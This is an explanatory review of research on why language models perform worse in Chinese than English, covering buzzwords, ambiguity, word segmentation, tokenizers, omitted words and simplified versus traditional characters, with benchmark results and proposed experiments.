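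In *CIBuzzBench*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models can also know a meaning and still choose wrongly. They tested six recent models on 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords. The models had to explain each buzzword in English, choose the best English equivalent from four options, and decide whether it was harmful.

GPT-5.5 correctly explained "4000+" as a coded curse on someone's whole family, based on the sound of the number, but chose "four thousand plus" as its equivalent. The phrase 月老辞职了 literally means "the god of marriage has resigned", and its documented meaning is that young people now put money before love. All six models chose "cupid quit" as the equivalent instead of "money over love".

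Most wrong choices were literal translations or expressions used in similar but not identical ways. Explanations of homophonic puns scored lowest, averaging 3.32 out of 5, just below those of metaphors and other stylistic devices at 3.34. Explanations of slang that did not depend on such devices averaged 4.19.

The language of the instructions made little difference. When choosing an equivalent, the models averaged 83.2 out of 100 with English instructions and 84.6 with Chinese ones. Their average score for explanations rose from 3.63 to 3.69 out of 5. Instructions in Chinese therefore did not make the models worse at interpreting ambiguous expressions. The buzzwords were Chinese in both cases, so these results do not measure a performance gap between Chinese and English.

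Most buzzwords are also poor evidence about ambiguity in ordinary Chinese, because someone who has never seen an expression may be unable to explain it even if it has only one meaning. English has new slang too, and neither benchmark includes a matching English test.

### Older and more ordinary words

*Can Large Language Model Comprehend Ancient Chinese?* (Zhang and Li, 2023) tested eight models on ACLUE, a benchmark of ancient Chinese, in which familiar characters can have less familiar senses. The models scored between 30.6% and 45.4% on questions that asked them to choose a character's meaning in a sentence or find the character with a given meaning. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

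Those scores were poor, but all eight models did better on this task than on the benchmark as a whole. ChatGLM2, for example, scored 45.4% on word meanings and 37.4% overall. Models scored only 19.4–28.8% on characters that ancient writers had borrowed to stand for others with a similar sound or shape, so words with several meanings were evidently not the hardest part of ancient Chinese.

These models are long out of date, and ancient Chinese is difficult for people too. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) found that explaining words in classical texts was hard even for postgraduate students of literature and history.

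Models of that period also had trouble with uncommon meanings of ordinary words in English, the language they knew best. In *Can large language models understand uncommon meanings of common words?*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2024) gave models English sentences that used words in less common senses, such as "cheap" to mean "poor quality". GPT-4 scored 3.9 points below a group of 16-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 scored 22.3 points below them.

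Word-in-context tests allow a closer comparison of the two languages. A model sees two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports results for a Llama model that had extra training on Chinese examples of this task. It scored 71.5% in Chinese and 70.7% in English on one collection, and 70.2% and 68.7% on another. The extra training probably favoured Chinese, so the small Chinese lead is weak evidence of better performance in Chinese, but neither collection shows a gap close to C3's 23 points.

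### Noticing ambiguity and resolving it

Models do much worse at detecting whether a Chinese sentence is ambiguous. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested eight models on this task, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, was right 65.6% of the time. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 94.7%.

Mo and colleagues found a similar weakness with ambiguous sentence structures. They built a collection of 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 were ambiguous. When models judged whether each one was ambiguous without reasoning first, their accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 62.7%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57.7%. Written reasoning helped in most cases, but models still sometimes missed the ambiguity or settled on one reading too early.

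An agent that doesn't notice that a user's instruction is ambiguous may act when it should ask a question, as Claude did with the two American contacts. But neither study tested English, so this weakness may not be specific to Chinese.

Ambiguity also matters little in most exam questions, which are supposed to have one clear meaning. A pupil who reads that someone 花了20元 ("spent 20 yuan") doesn't need to notice that 花 can also mean "flower", because the word "yuan" makes the meaning clear. GPT-5 solved every Chinese problem in the corrected MGSM, so any ambiguous words there did not stop it.

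### An experiment that would test the explanation

The most direct test would be to ask the same Chinese question twice, once with an ambiguous word and once with a clear synonym. For example:

- **Ambiguous word:** 小丽有50元，花了20元，还剩多少元？
- **Clear synonym:** 小丽有50元，花费了20元，还剩多少元？

Both mean "Xiao Li had 50 yuan and spent 20. How many yuan are left?" The only change is from 花 to 花费, which means "to spend" but not "flower". If models did better on the clear version across many such pairs, ambiguity would be a likely cause of the difference.

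The same experiment in English would show whether clearer words help Chinese more. Suppose that a model got these scores:

| Version | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Clear synonyms | 91% | 87% | 4 |

Clearer words raise the Chinese score by 3 points and the English score by 1, so the difference in ambiguity would account for 2 points of the original 6-point gap.

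Any rewording can change a model's answer, so researchers would also need control questions in which they replaced one unambiguous word with another. Native speakers would have to check that each new sentence was as natural as the original and meant the same. The answer should also depend on the replaced word, since a model might solve the problem above from the numbers alone.

The effect could easily be too small for a short test to detect. Suppose clearer words changed the result on 5% of questions and raised accuracy by 2 points. A study would then need about 1,000 pairs of questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

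A second experiment could use parallel Chinese and English questions and group them by how many meanings the key word has in each language. If ambiguity causes the performance gap, the gap should be largest where the Chinese word has many meanings and its English counterpart has few. It should shrink or reverse where the English word is more ambiguous.

The groups would need words of similar frequency, because words with many meanings also tend to be common and so appear more often in training data. Researchers should also count unrelated meanings separately from related senses, because the two had opposite effects on human readers.

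No one seems to have published either experiment in full. Wu, Liu and colleagues come closest to the synonym test. Their collection includes 152 sentences whose ambiguity comes from a word with several related meanings, and native speakers wrote a clear version of each sentence for every possible reading. But they used these to test whether models could notice and explain ambiguity, and did not compare accuracy on ordinary questions before and after rewording.

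*NEO-BENCH* (2024) includes a similar replacement test in English. Annotators replaced new words in sentences with other words that fitted the context. The replacement did not have to be a synonym, so the meaning could change along with the difficulty.

Much of the material for the experiment with parallel questions already exists. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) used 49,340 sentence pairs in each of English, Chinese and German. In each pair, one sentence makes sense and the other does not, as in "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". The team tested only small, older models and did not group the pairs by how many meanings their words have. Someone could count the meanings and test current models on the same sentences.

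## Do missing word boundaries, tokens or omitted words lower Chinese scores?

Missing word boundaries and extra tokens probably explain little of the gap on ordinary questions. Tokens matter more when a model has to count or take apart characters, which few tests require. Omitted words may cause some errors, because most models did better when a program translated sentences with omitted words into English, though translation also changes much else in a sentence.

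### Word boundaries

Readers can divide the string 武汉市长江大桥 in two ways:

| Division | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 武汉市 / 长江 / 大桥 | Wuhan City / Yangtze River / Bridge |
| 武汉 / 市长 / 江大桥 | Wuhan / mayor / Jiang Daqiao (a person's name) |

The character 长 is part of the river's name in the first reading and part of "mayor" in the second. A model that divides a sentence into the wrong words will misunderstand it. If this happens often, marking word boundaries should raise Chinese scores.

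Simple software can divide Chinese text into the wrong words. According to *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025), programs that rely on word frequency, such as Jieba, may split 武汉市长 ("mayor of Wuhan") into 武汉市 ("Wuhan City") and 长 ("long") because both are common.

A language model can use the rest of the sentence instead. If the text continues "opened to traffic in 1957", the string must refer to the bridge. Mo and colleagues also found that models tend to choose the dominant reading of an ambiguous sentence, which would usually be correct in this case.

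Chinese characters give clues to word boundaries. *Universal Word Segmentation* (2018) tested a program that finds words in many languages, and removed the spaces from text in languages that normally use them. With similar amounts of training data, the program did worse on that text than on Chinese. The paper's explanation is that Chinese has so many different characters that each one reveals more about where words begin and end.

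Supplying word boundaries had mixed results in older models. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (2019) found that models given single characters predicted Chinese text better than models given whole words, and that adding word information made the character models worse. *MarkBERT* (2022) inserted markers between words and reported that this improved BERT, an earlier type of language model. No one seems to have published a test that gives a current model the same Chinese questions with and without spaces between words.

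The closest recent evidence is *ChLogic* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of logical reasoning that includes 100 Chinese questions with unclear word boundaries or sentence structure. GLM-5.1 got all of them right and Qwen3-32B got 40%. When a program translated the questions into English, Qwen3-32B rose to 52% and Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, rose from 51% to 100%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 74%. Unclear boundaries may lower some models' scores, but these questions are deliberately difficult, and the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text.

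### How a tokenizer cuts Chinese

GPT-4o's byte-level tokenizer would probably cut 中国茶茎 ("Chinese tea stems") into four tokens:

| Text | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 中国 ("China") | E4 B8 AD E5 9B BD | One token for two characters |
| 茶 ("tea") | E8 8C B6 | One token for one character |
| 茎 ("stem") | E8 8C 8E | Two tokens, E8 8C and 8E, for parts of one character |

The last two rows come from *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025). The first row is based on the assumption that a word as common as 中国 has its own token.

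Of the 4,895 characters in a Chinese database that Haslett used, GPT-4o splits 57% into multiple tokens, and the older GPT-4 splits 89%. The split characters tend to be rare, so they make up a much smaller share of ordinary text.

A tokenizer can also join characters from different words. If its vocabulary contains 市长 ("mayor"), it might use that token in the name of the Wuhan bridge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote questions to exploit this weakness in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*. According to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), these questions lowered the scores of leading models of the time, particularly in Chinese. But ordinary test questions are not designed to exploit this weakness.

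### Does Chinese need more tokens?

Chinese needs more tokens than English under most current tokenizers, but not all. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations:

| Tokenizer | Chinese tokens per 100 English tokens | French tokens per 100 English tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 95 | 155 |
| Qwen3 | 103 | 156 |
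| Gemma 3 | 109 | 141 |
| Claude, generation 5 | 115 | 145 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 126 | 136 |
| Llama 3 | 131 | 158 |
| Mistral Tekken | 140 | 131 |

*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) concluded from 23 descriptions of software problems that the difference in token counts between Chinese and English depends largely on how much of a tokenizer's vocabulary is Chinese. An older GLM tokenizer needed about 8% fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, while an older OpenAI tokenizer needed 15% more.

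*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained new tokenizers on matching English and foreign text for seven languages with large differences in token count, including Mandarin. This reduced the extra tokens only slightly.

Extra tokens cost money and count toward the model's token limit. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a 128,000-token limit fits only as much news in Chinese as about 102,000 tokens would in English. A model can therefore reach the limit and fail a long task, as happened in some Chinese attempts on OmnilingualGAIA2. Short exam questions stay far below the limit.

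If extra tokens also made models reason worse, the gap should be largest where Chinese needs the most tokens. Several results from earlier sections do not fit this prediction:

- DeepSeek-V3 did better in English on the PHYSELITE physics problems, although its tokenizer needs fewer tokens for Chinese.
- Gemma 3 12B had a gap of 7.6 points on the corrected MGSM, while GPT-5 had none, although Gemma's tokenizer is more economical with Chinese.
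- Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 97.7% of its English score in both Chinese and French. If it uses the same tokenizer as the other recent Claude models, French needs far more tokens than Chinese.

XLGoBench found no clear link between token counts and performance gaps between languages either. The models differ in many other ways, so token counts could still have a small effect.

### What happens when researchers change the tokens

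Altıntaş and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment on tokenizers, training 14 models with the same design and mix of training data but different tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

The team asked 40 easy questions in English, Chinese, Italian, Turkish and Farsi, then changed the text in realistic ways, for example by adding typing errors. Typing errors and similar noise lowered accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Tokenizers that split text into fewer tokens were not more robust. The most robust one had a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens and was trained entirely on English.

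This suggests that a model's tokenizer affects how well it handles messy text. It does not show that tokenizers cause a gap on clean text, because the team chose questions that most of its models could answer. The 21% figure also combines Chinese with three other languages.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on English questions split into single letters, without retraining them on text split this way. On average across 20 tests, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. The models that did better with normal tokens also handled the unusual ones better, so stronger models may depend less on their usual tokens. Because the experiment used English text and replaced familiar tokens with unfamiliar ones, it does not show how much a better tokenizer would help in Chinese.

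Splitting characters into several tokens can also distort a model's judgement of meaning. Two characters with unrelated meanings can begin with the same token, as 骆 ("camel") and 骶 ("tailbone") do in GPT-4o. Haslett asked models to rate how similar two characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. Sharing a first token raised the rating by 0.26 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1, after allowing for real similarities between the characters.

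But the models saw these characters without a sentence to make their meaning clear. Using a single token for each character may not help either. In other experiments, Haslett found that models were less accurate at comparing single-token characters than characters split into three tokens. Misleading tokens also affected how models grouped words in 12 European languages, so the problem is not limited to Chinese.

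### Counting characters and taking them apart

Some tasks depend on how a word is written and hardly on what it means. A model may know that 明 means "bright" but be unable to work out that the character consists of 日 ("sun") and 月 ("moon"), because its tokens do not show the parts.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 35,927 questions in Chinese, English and Korean. Five of its ten tasks involve whole words or characters, such as counting how often one occurs or sorting sentences by length. The other five involve the internal structure of words or characters, such as counting the parts of a character or recognising one from a grid of dots.

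| | English | Chinese | Korean | Gap between English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 91.5% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 3.9 |
| o3 | 86.7% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1% | 59.7% | 48.3% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45.0% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9% | 27.9% | 25.8% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.1% | 45.8% | 27.6% | −6.7 |
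| Doubao-Pro | 18.4% | 33.2% | 15.3% | −14.8 |

Of the 31 models in the comparison, all now old, 25 did better in English than in Chinese. The other six, all from Chinese companies, did better in Chinese. Most models did worse in Korean than in Chinese, although Korean has an alphabet and puts spaces between words.

Counting the letters in an English word is not fully comparable to counting the parts of a Chinese character, so the gaps show little about how well models understand Chinese sentences.

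Zhao and colleagues blame a shortage of Chinese and Korean training data, tokenizers that break up characters, and the complexity of the two languages. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on similar tasks, its score rose from 14.6% to 32.9% in English but only from 13.9% to 18.3% in Chinese. The gap between English and Chinese grew from 0.7 points to 14.7, even though the tokenizer stayed the same. The tokenizer may still have limited how much the model could learn about Chinese characters.

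Changing the tokens can help with this kind of task. When Zheng and colleagues split English text into single letters, Llama 3.1 8B's score on counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. A similar experiment in Chinese would have to give the model the parts of each character, because splitting the text into single characters would not show them.

### Omitted words and small words

Chinese often leaves out words that English needs. For example, 小明给了小红3个苹果，还剩2个 means "Xiao Ming gave Xiao Hong 3 apples and had 2 left." The Chinese doesn't state who had 2 left, so the reader has to infer that it was Xiao Ming. A model that assigned the 2 remaining apples to Xiao Hong would answer a question about them incorrectly.

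Chinese can also leave out words, such as "if", that show how the parts of a sentence are logically related. 下雨就不去, literally "rain then not go", can mean "If it rains, we won't go." *Proposition from the Perspective of Chinese Language* (2023) points out that the logic of such sentences is often clear without the missing words.

When Chinese does state the logic, a small change can matter:

| Chinese | Meaning |
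|---|---|
| 只要报名成功，就能参加考试 | Anyone who registers successfully can take the exam |
| 只有报名成功，才能参加考试 | Only people who register successfully can take the exam |
| 他们都不去 | None of them are going |
| 他们不都去 | Not all of them are going |

English has similar pairs, such as "if" and "only if", so these words would explain a gap in scores only if models misread them more often in Chinese than in English.

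### Logic questions in English and Chinese

ChLogic tests this with 5,000 logic problems, each in one English version and five Chinese ones. Zhou and colleagues used a model to turn each of 100 logical patterns, 60 easier and 40 harder, into 50 everyday situations. Each pattern determined the correct answer in advance, and people reviewed the wording. One Chinese version follows the English closely, while the other four are more natural, more colloquial, phrased as rhetorical questions, or deliberately confusing.

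The table compares the English with the closest Chinese version. The last column gives scores after DeepSeek-V3 translated that Chinese version back into English.

| Model | Problems | English | Chinese | Gap in points | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Easier | 98.4% | 90.5% | 7.9 | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Easier | 99.1% | 93.6% | 5.5 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Easier | 99.1% | 95.7% | 3.3 | 99.3% |
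| Ministral-8B | Easier | 92.0% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 91.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Easier | 98.3% | 92.6% | 5.7 | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harder | 80.5% | 52.5% | 28.0 | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Harder | 93.0% | 58.3% | 34.7 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harder | 96.1% | 83.1% | 13.0 | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B | Harder | 68.6% | 64.6% | 4.0 | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Harder | 84.7% | 81.0% | 3.7 | 63.0% |

All five models did worse in Chinese, but ordinary conditionals do not seem to be the cause. On problems of the form "If A, then B. A is true. Therefore B is true", every model scored 100% in both languages.

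Much of the gap on the easier problems comes from questions about whether two statements are logically equivalent, such as "not both A and B" and "either not A or not B". These questions make up 15% of the easier problems but account for 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the model. Few everyday questions require such comparisons.

Translating the problems back into English nearly removed the gap on the easier ones. This fits the idea that the Chinese wording caused mistakes, but the translator may also have made awkward sentences clearer. On the harder problems, translation lowered GLM-5.1's score by 18 points, so translation does not simply remove the effect of Chinese.

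GLM-5.1's score on the easier problems fell further, to 78.9%, when the Chinese was phrased as a rhetorical question. The paper had no rhetorical version in English for comparison. Its example of the Chinese version also leaves out a premise that the other versions state, so it is not quite the same problem.

Models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. The gap might be smaller for models that can work through the sentence before answering.

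### What translation did to omitted words

ChLogic also has a Chinese-only part, with 100 questions on each of 15 features of Chinese. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". These are the average scores of the same five models on six of those features, before and after translation into English:

| Feature | Chinese | English translation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not all" and "none" | 63.0% | 89.0% | +26.0 |
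| Omitted words | 53.8% | 77.8% | +24.0 |
| Words with several meanings | 83.4% | 98.4% | +15.0 |
| Vague quantities, such as "most" | 60.2% | 69.4% | +9.2 |
| Double or multiple negatives | 53.0% | 54.0% | +1.0 |
| "As long as", "only if" and "unless" | 65.4% | 66.0% | +0.6 |

Conditional words and multiple negatives were about as hard in English as in Chinese. Omitted words seem more likely to explain lower Chinese scores, because English usually requires the subject or object that Chinese can leave out. C3 provides little evidence either way, since the models it tested were poor at supplying omitted words in both languages and the Chinese and English questions differed.

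But the averages hide large differences between models. On omitted words, Ministral-8B's score rose from 20% to 100% after translation, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 65% to 61%. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B scored 75% and the much larger Qwen3-32B only 20%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at understanding Chinese. It may have had a different threshold for answering "unknown".

A better experiment would restore only the missing words. For example, researchers could change the apple sentence to 小明给了小红3个苹果，小明还剩2个, which states that Xiao Ming had two left. No one seems to have published such a test. If restoring words raised scores across many questions and adding unnecessary words did not, omission would be a likely cause of the original mistakes.

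## Does it matter whether Chinese is written in simplified or traditional characters?

The choice of characters seems to matter little for most models. When researchers converted exam questions from traditional to simplified characters, the scores of models without special training in traditional Chinese rose or fell by about 2 points at most. Larger differences appear when questions depend on words or facts specific to one region.

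### Different codes for the same word

Computers store a simplified character and its traditional counterpart as separate characters if their forms differ. For example, 书 (simplified) and 書 (traditional) both mean "book", but in UTF-8 the first is stored as the bytes E4 B9 A6 and the second as E6 9B B8. Nothing in these codes links the two, so a model has to learn from how they are used that they are the same word. About two thirds of characters look the same in both scripts, which helps.

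Models are probably trained on far more simplified than traditional Chinese. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a collection of web text with 2.35 trillion characters of simplified Chinese and 0.29 trillion of traditional, a ratio of about eight to one. A tokenizer trained on such a mixture is also more likely to split traditional words into pieces than simplified ones. But traditional Chinese is not scarce. The same collection has 0.45 trillion characters of Dutch, and Dutch needs several letters for what Chinese writes with one character, so the traditional Chinese text probably holds more content.

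Splitting words into more pieces may not do much harm by itself. *TMMLU+* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models of about 7 billion parameters on Taiwanese exam questions. Models whose tokenizers produced more tokens tended to score lower (correlation −0.74). However, two versions of a DeepSeek model with the same tokenizer scored 26.3% and 35.2%, so training mattered too.

### One simplified character for two traditional ones

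Converting between the scripts is not always a matter of swapping one character for another:

| Simplified | Traditional | Pronunciation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 发信 | 發信 | fāxìn | to send a letter |
| 短发 | 短髮 | duǎnfà | short hair |

Traditional Chinese uses 發 for "send out" and 髮 for "hair", while simplified Chinese uses 发 for both. A program converting 短髮 ("short hair") to simplified characters can replace 髮 with 发, but to convert 短发 back, it has to work out which traditional character 发 stands for. If it always picks 發, it will wrongly write 短發.

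Tam and colleagues give the example of 丑, which in simplified Chinese can mean "ugly" or the period from 1 to 3 a.m. Traditional Chinese writes "ugly" as 醜 and keeps 丑 for the time. Converting from traditional to simplified is occasionally ambiguous too. Traditional 乾 becomes 干 when it means "dry", but stays 乾 in the name of the Qianlong Emperor (乾隆).

Neighbouring characters usually make the meaning of a homograph clear, as 短 ("short") does in 短发 ("short hair"), so homographs probably don't make simplified text much harder for models than traditional text with the same content.

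### Script, vocabulary and knowledge

A test from Taiwan and a test from mainland China usually differ in more than their characters:

| Difference | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 商标 ("brand") | 商標 |
| Vocabulary | 鼠标 ("computer mouse") | 滑鼠 |
| Vocabulary | 内存 ("computer memory") | 記憶體 |
| Knowledge | The year 2026 | Year 115 of the Minguo calendar |

Converting the characters changes only the script. It turns 記憶體 into 记忆体, which is not the usual mainland word for computer memory. It also doesn't supply knowledge that a model lacks. For example, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, found that Llama 3.3 70B gave 2027 as the equivalent of Minguo year 115, which is one year too late.

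Vocabulary also varies between places that share a script. In Singapore and Malaysia, 做工 commonly means "to work", but in mainland China it usually means the workmanship of an object. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4-32B at first interpreted the word correctly in a question about low wages, but then accepted a reply about handicrafts.

### Regional words and names

In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the right regional words. They chose 110 things with different names in mainland China and Taiwan, gave 11 models a definition of each, and asked for the word. The correct answer was the mainland word if the question was in simplified characters and the Taiwanese word if it was in traditional characters. Each model answered every question 15 times.

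Ten of the 11 models were right significantly more often in simplified Chinese. The exception was Breeze, a model designed for traditional Chinese, which did about equally well in both. Taiwan-LLM, also designed for traditional Chinese, still did better in simplified.

The models often identified the right item but gave the other region's word for it. In traditional Chinese, they did this in at least three of the 15 attempts for an average of 37.5 of the 110 words, compared with 4.4 in simplified. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers that matched neither region's word was about the same in both scripts. These three models evidently understood the definitions equally well in both scripts, so the results are not evidence that they read traditional characters less accurately.

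The scoring is also based on the assumption that people who write in traditional characters want Taiwanese vocabulary. For a question about pineapple, the expected word was 鳳梨, and 菠蘿 counted as a swap, although 菠蘿 is the ordinary word in Hong Kong.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too few examples of the Taiwanese words. Developers rarely publish their training text, so the team counted the words in nine public collections of Chinese text. For words that models often swapped, the mainland version was relatively more common than it was for other words, even in collections in traditional characters. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

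A second task had the opposite result. The team gave models lists of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names and asked them to choose the employee who seemed best qualified. The question has no right answer, so an ideal model would refuse to choose. Most models picked Taiwanese names more than half the time, whether the instructions were in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese.

The researchers tested several possible reasons:

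| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Match names by how common they are in each region | The preference hardly changed |
| Gender | Include equal numbers of male and female names | The preference shrank somewhat, but most models still had it |
| Favoured characters | Compare names that differ only in the surname | Models tended to choose the surname they were more likely to generate |
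| Script | Offer the same names in both scripts | Most models now preferred the simplified version |

Lyu and colleagues also found that most tokenizers split traditional names into more tokens, and they suggest that this contributes to the preference for Taiwanese names. But when the last test in the table offered the same names in both scripts, most models switched to simplified, so the original preference probably came from the names themselves rather than the script. That test used only six names, all of them typically female.

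### The same exam questions in both scripts

Two experiments converted exam questions from traditional to simplified characters and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Tam and colleagues used TMMLU+, a set of 22,690 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Taiwanese exams. They reported that multilingual models and models developed mainly for simplified Chinese did better on the converted questions.

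Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, did the same with 26,698 questions in a test called HKMMLU. They found that 12 of 20 models did better in traditional characters. These are some of the results from both tests:

| Test | Model | Traditional | Simplified | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMMLU+ | Gemini Pro | 49.9% | 51.5% | +1.6 |
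| TMMLU+ | GPT-3.5 | 41.8% | 41.9% | +0.1 |
| TMMLU+ | Qwen-14B | 50.5% | 51.3% | +0.8 |
| TMMLU+ | Qwen-7B | 40.0% | 42.1% | +2.1 |
| TMMLU+ | Breeze-7B | 36.1% | 35.7% | −0.4 |
| TMMLU+ | Taiwan-LLaMa-13B | 21.3% | 16.0% | −5.3 |
| HKMMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8% | 74.0% | −0.8 |
| HKMMLU | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 69.9% | −0.4 |
| HKMMLU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7% | 66.9% | +0.2 |
| HKMMLU | GLM-4-9B | 49.0% | 50.9% | +1.9 |
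| HKMMLU | Llama 3.1 70B | 58.7% | 56.9% | −1.8 |
| HKMMLU | Llama-3-Taiwan-70B | 67.4% | 65.1% | −2.3 |
| HKMMLU | Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | 51.9% | 48.4% | −3.5 |

Script made little difference to average scores on HKMMLU. The 20 models averaged 57.0% in traditional characters and 56.7% in simplified. Nearly all of that difference came from the two Llama-3-Taiwan models, which had extra training on traditional Chinese.

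The experiments also used different conversion methods. Tam and colleagues used OpenCC, a program that looks up characters and phrases in conversion tables. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the questions, which could change the wording more. GPT-4o could have replaced Hong Kong vocabulary with mainland vocabulary, clarified a sentence or introduced a mistake. Their result may therefore reflect more than a change of script.

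Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage of traditional characters to the content of their test. More than half the questions are on subjects specific to Hong Kong, such as its law and party politics, and models may have learned these facts mainly from traditional text. The average score in social sciences was 1.3 points higher in traditional characters, while the average in science and mathematics was 0.6 points higher in simplified. Models can also answer political questions differently in the two scripts, which also suggests that the training text in the two scripts differs in content.

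However, the results from TMMLU+ do not fit this explanation well. Its social science questions include Taiwanese geography and politics, yet Gemini Pro and both Qwen models did better on them in simplified characters. These models were older than those in the Hong Kong experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

With effects this small, the scoring program could also matter. Taiwan-LLaMa-13B scored below the 25% expected from guessing in both scripts, so the program may have failed to recognize many of its answers. Huang and colleagues found this problem with Taiwanese exam questions. Their instructions used the character 甲, a traditional label for the first item in a list, as an example answer. Mistral-Large-675B copied this style instead of answering with A, B, C or D, and scored 58.2%. Its score rose to 83.9% when the team removed the example, a much larger change than any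 in the table.

### Hotel reviews from Taiwan and mainland China

Exams do not show how models handle everyday writing. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 22,918 pairs of Booking.com reviews, each with one review by a user from Taiwan and one by a user from mainland China. The reviews in each pair were about the same hotel and had similar lengths and ratings. The models had to predict each rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

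When the reviews appeared as plain paragraphs, GPT-4o predicted the exact rating for 25.0% of the mainland reviews and 22.2% of the Taiwanese ones. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32.8% and 30.4%. The other four models were also more accurate on the mainland reviews, by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

The script may have little to do with these gaps. The team also asked ten native speakers from both places to guess the ratings of 100 reviews, and excluded two who did unusually poorly. The other eight were right 37.0% of the time for mainland reviews and 28.8% for Taiwanese ones. The researchers had converted the characters so that everyone read every review in their own script. The difference must therefore have come from something else, such as how clearly the reviewers expressed their opinions, and that may have affected the models too.

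Tang and colleagues also used Google Translate to turn the Taiwanese reviews into mainland Chinese. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, depending on the layout of the review. Its original gap was 1.6 to 2.8 points, so conversion removed less than half of it. Google Translate may also have changed some vocabulary, so the effect of the script alone could be even smaller.

The team grouped the reviews by the users' stated nationality or region, not by script, which is another complication. About a quarter of the Taiwanese reviews and almost a third of the mainland ones contained characters outside the expected set.

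### Results from 2026

Recent models can do very well in traditional characters. On OpenTWBench, the best score was 96.4% on Taiwanese national examinations and 91.6% on a set of difficult questions about everyday life in Taiwan. Gemini models took the top three places on both. The benchmark has no simplified version, so these scores do not show whether the models would have done better in simplified characters.

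RegioZH provides a newer comparison of regions. Native annotators wrote 2,607 questions about local expressions, and Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Region | Script | Models' average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Traditional | 60.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | Simplified | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | Simplified | 54.2% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | Traditional | 39.4% | 81.5% |
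| Singapore | Simplified | 31.5% | 79.5% |

The models' average score was highest for a region that uses traditional characters and lowest for one that uses simplified. Each region has different questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but people did about equally well on all five sets. Script does not determine how well models understand local expressions.

Zheng and colleagues also converted the questions from traditional to simplified characters and ran the test again. Accuracy on the Taiwanese questions rose from 61.0% to 61.6%, a difference of about three questions. Accuracy on the Hong Kong questions fell from 10.2% to 8.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The scores before conversion match those of SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, so these figures probably do not describe stronger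 models.

Script is only part of what distinguishes the Hong Kong text. Most of the Hong Kong questions are in written Cantonese, which also differs from standard written Chinese in vocabulary and grammar. To see how much this mattered, the team compared the internal representations (lists of numbers computed from text) that GLM-4-32B produced for informal expressions from Hong Kong and from other regions. The distance between them was 1.215, where zero means no difference. It fell to 0.75 when the team changed the characters to simplified, and to 0.11 when they also rewrote the expressions in formal standard Chinese.

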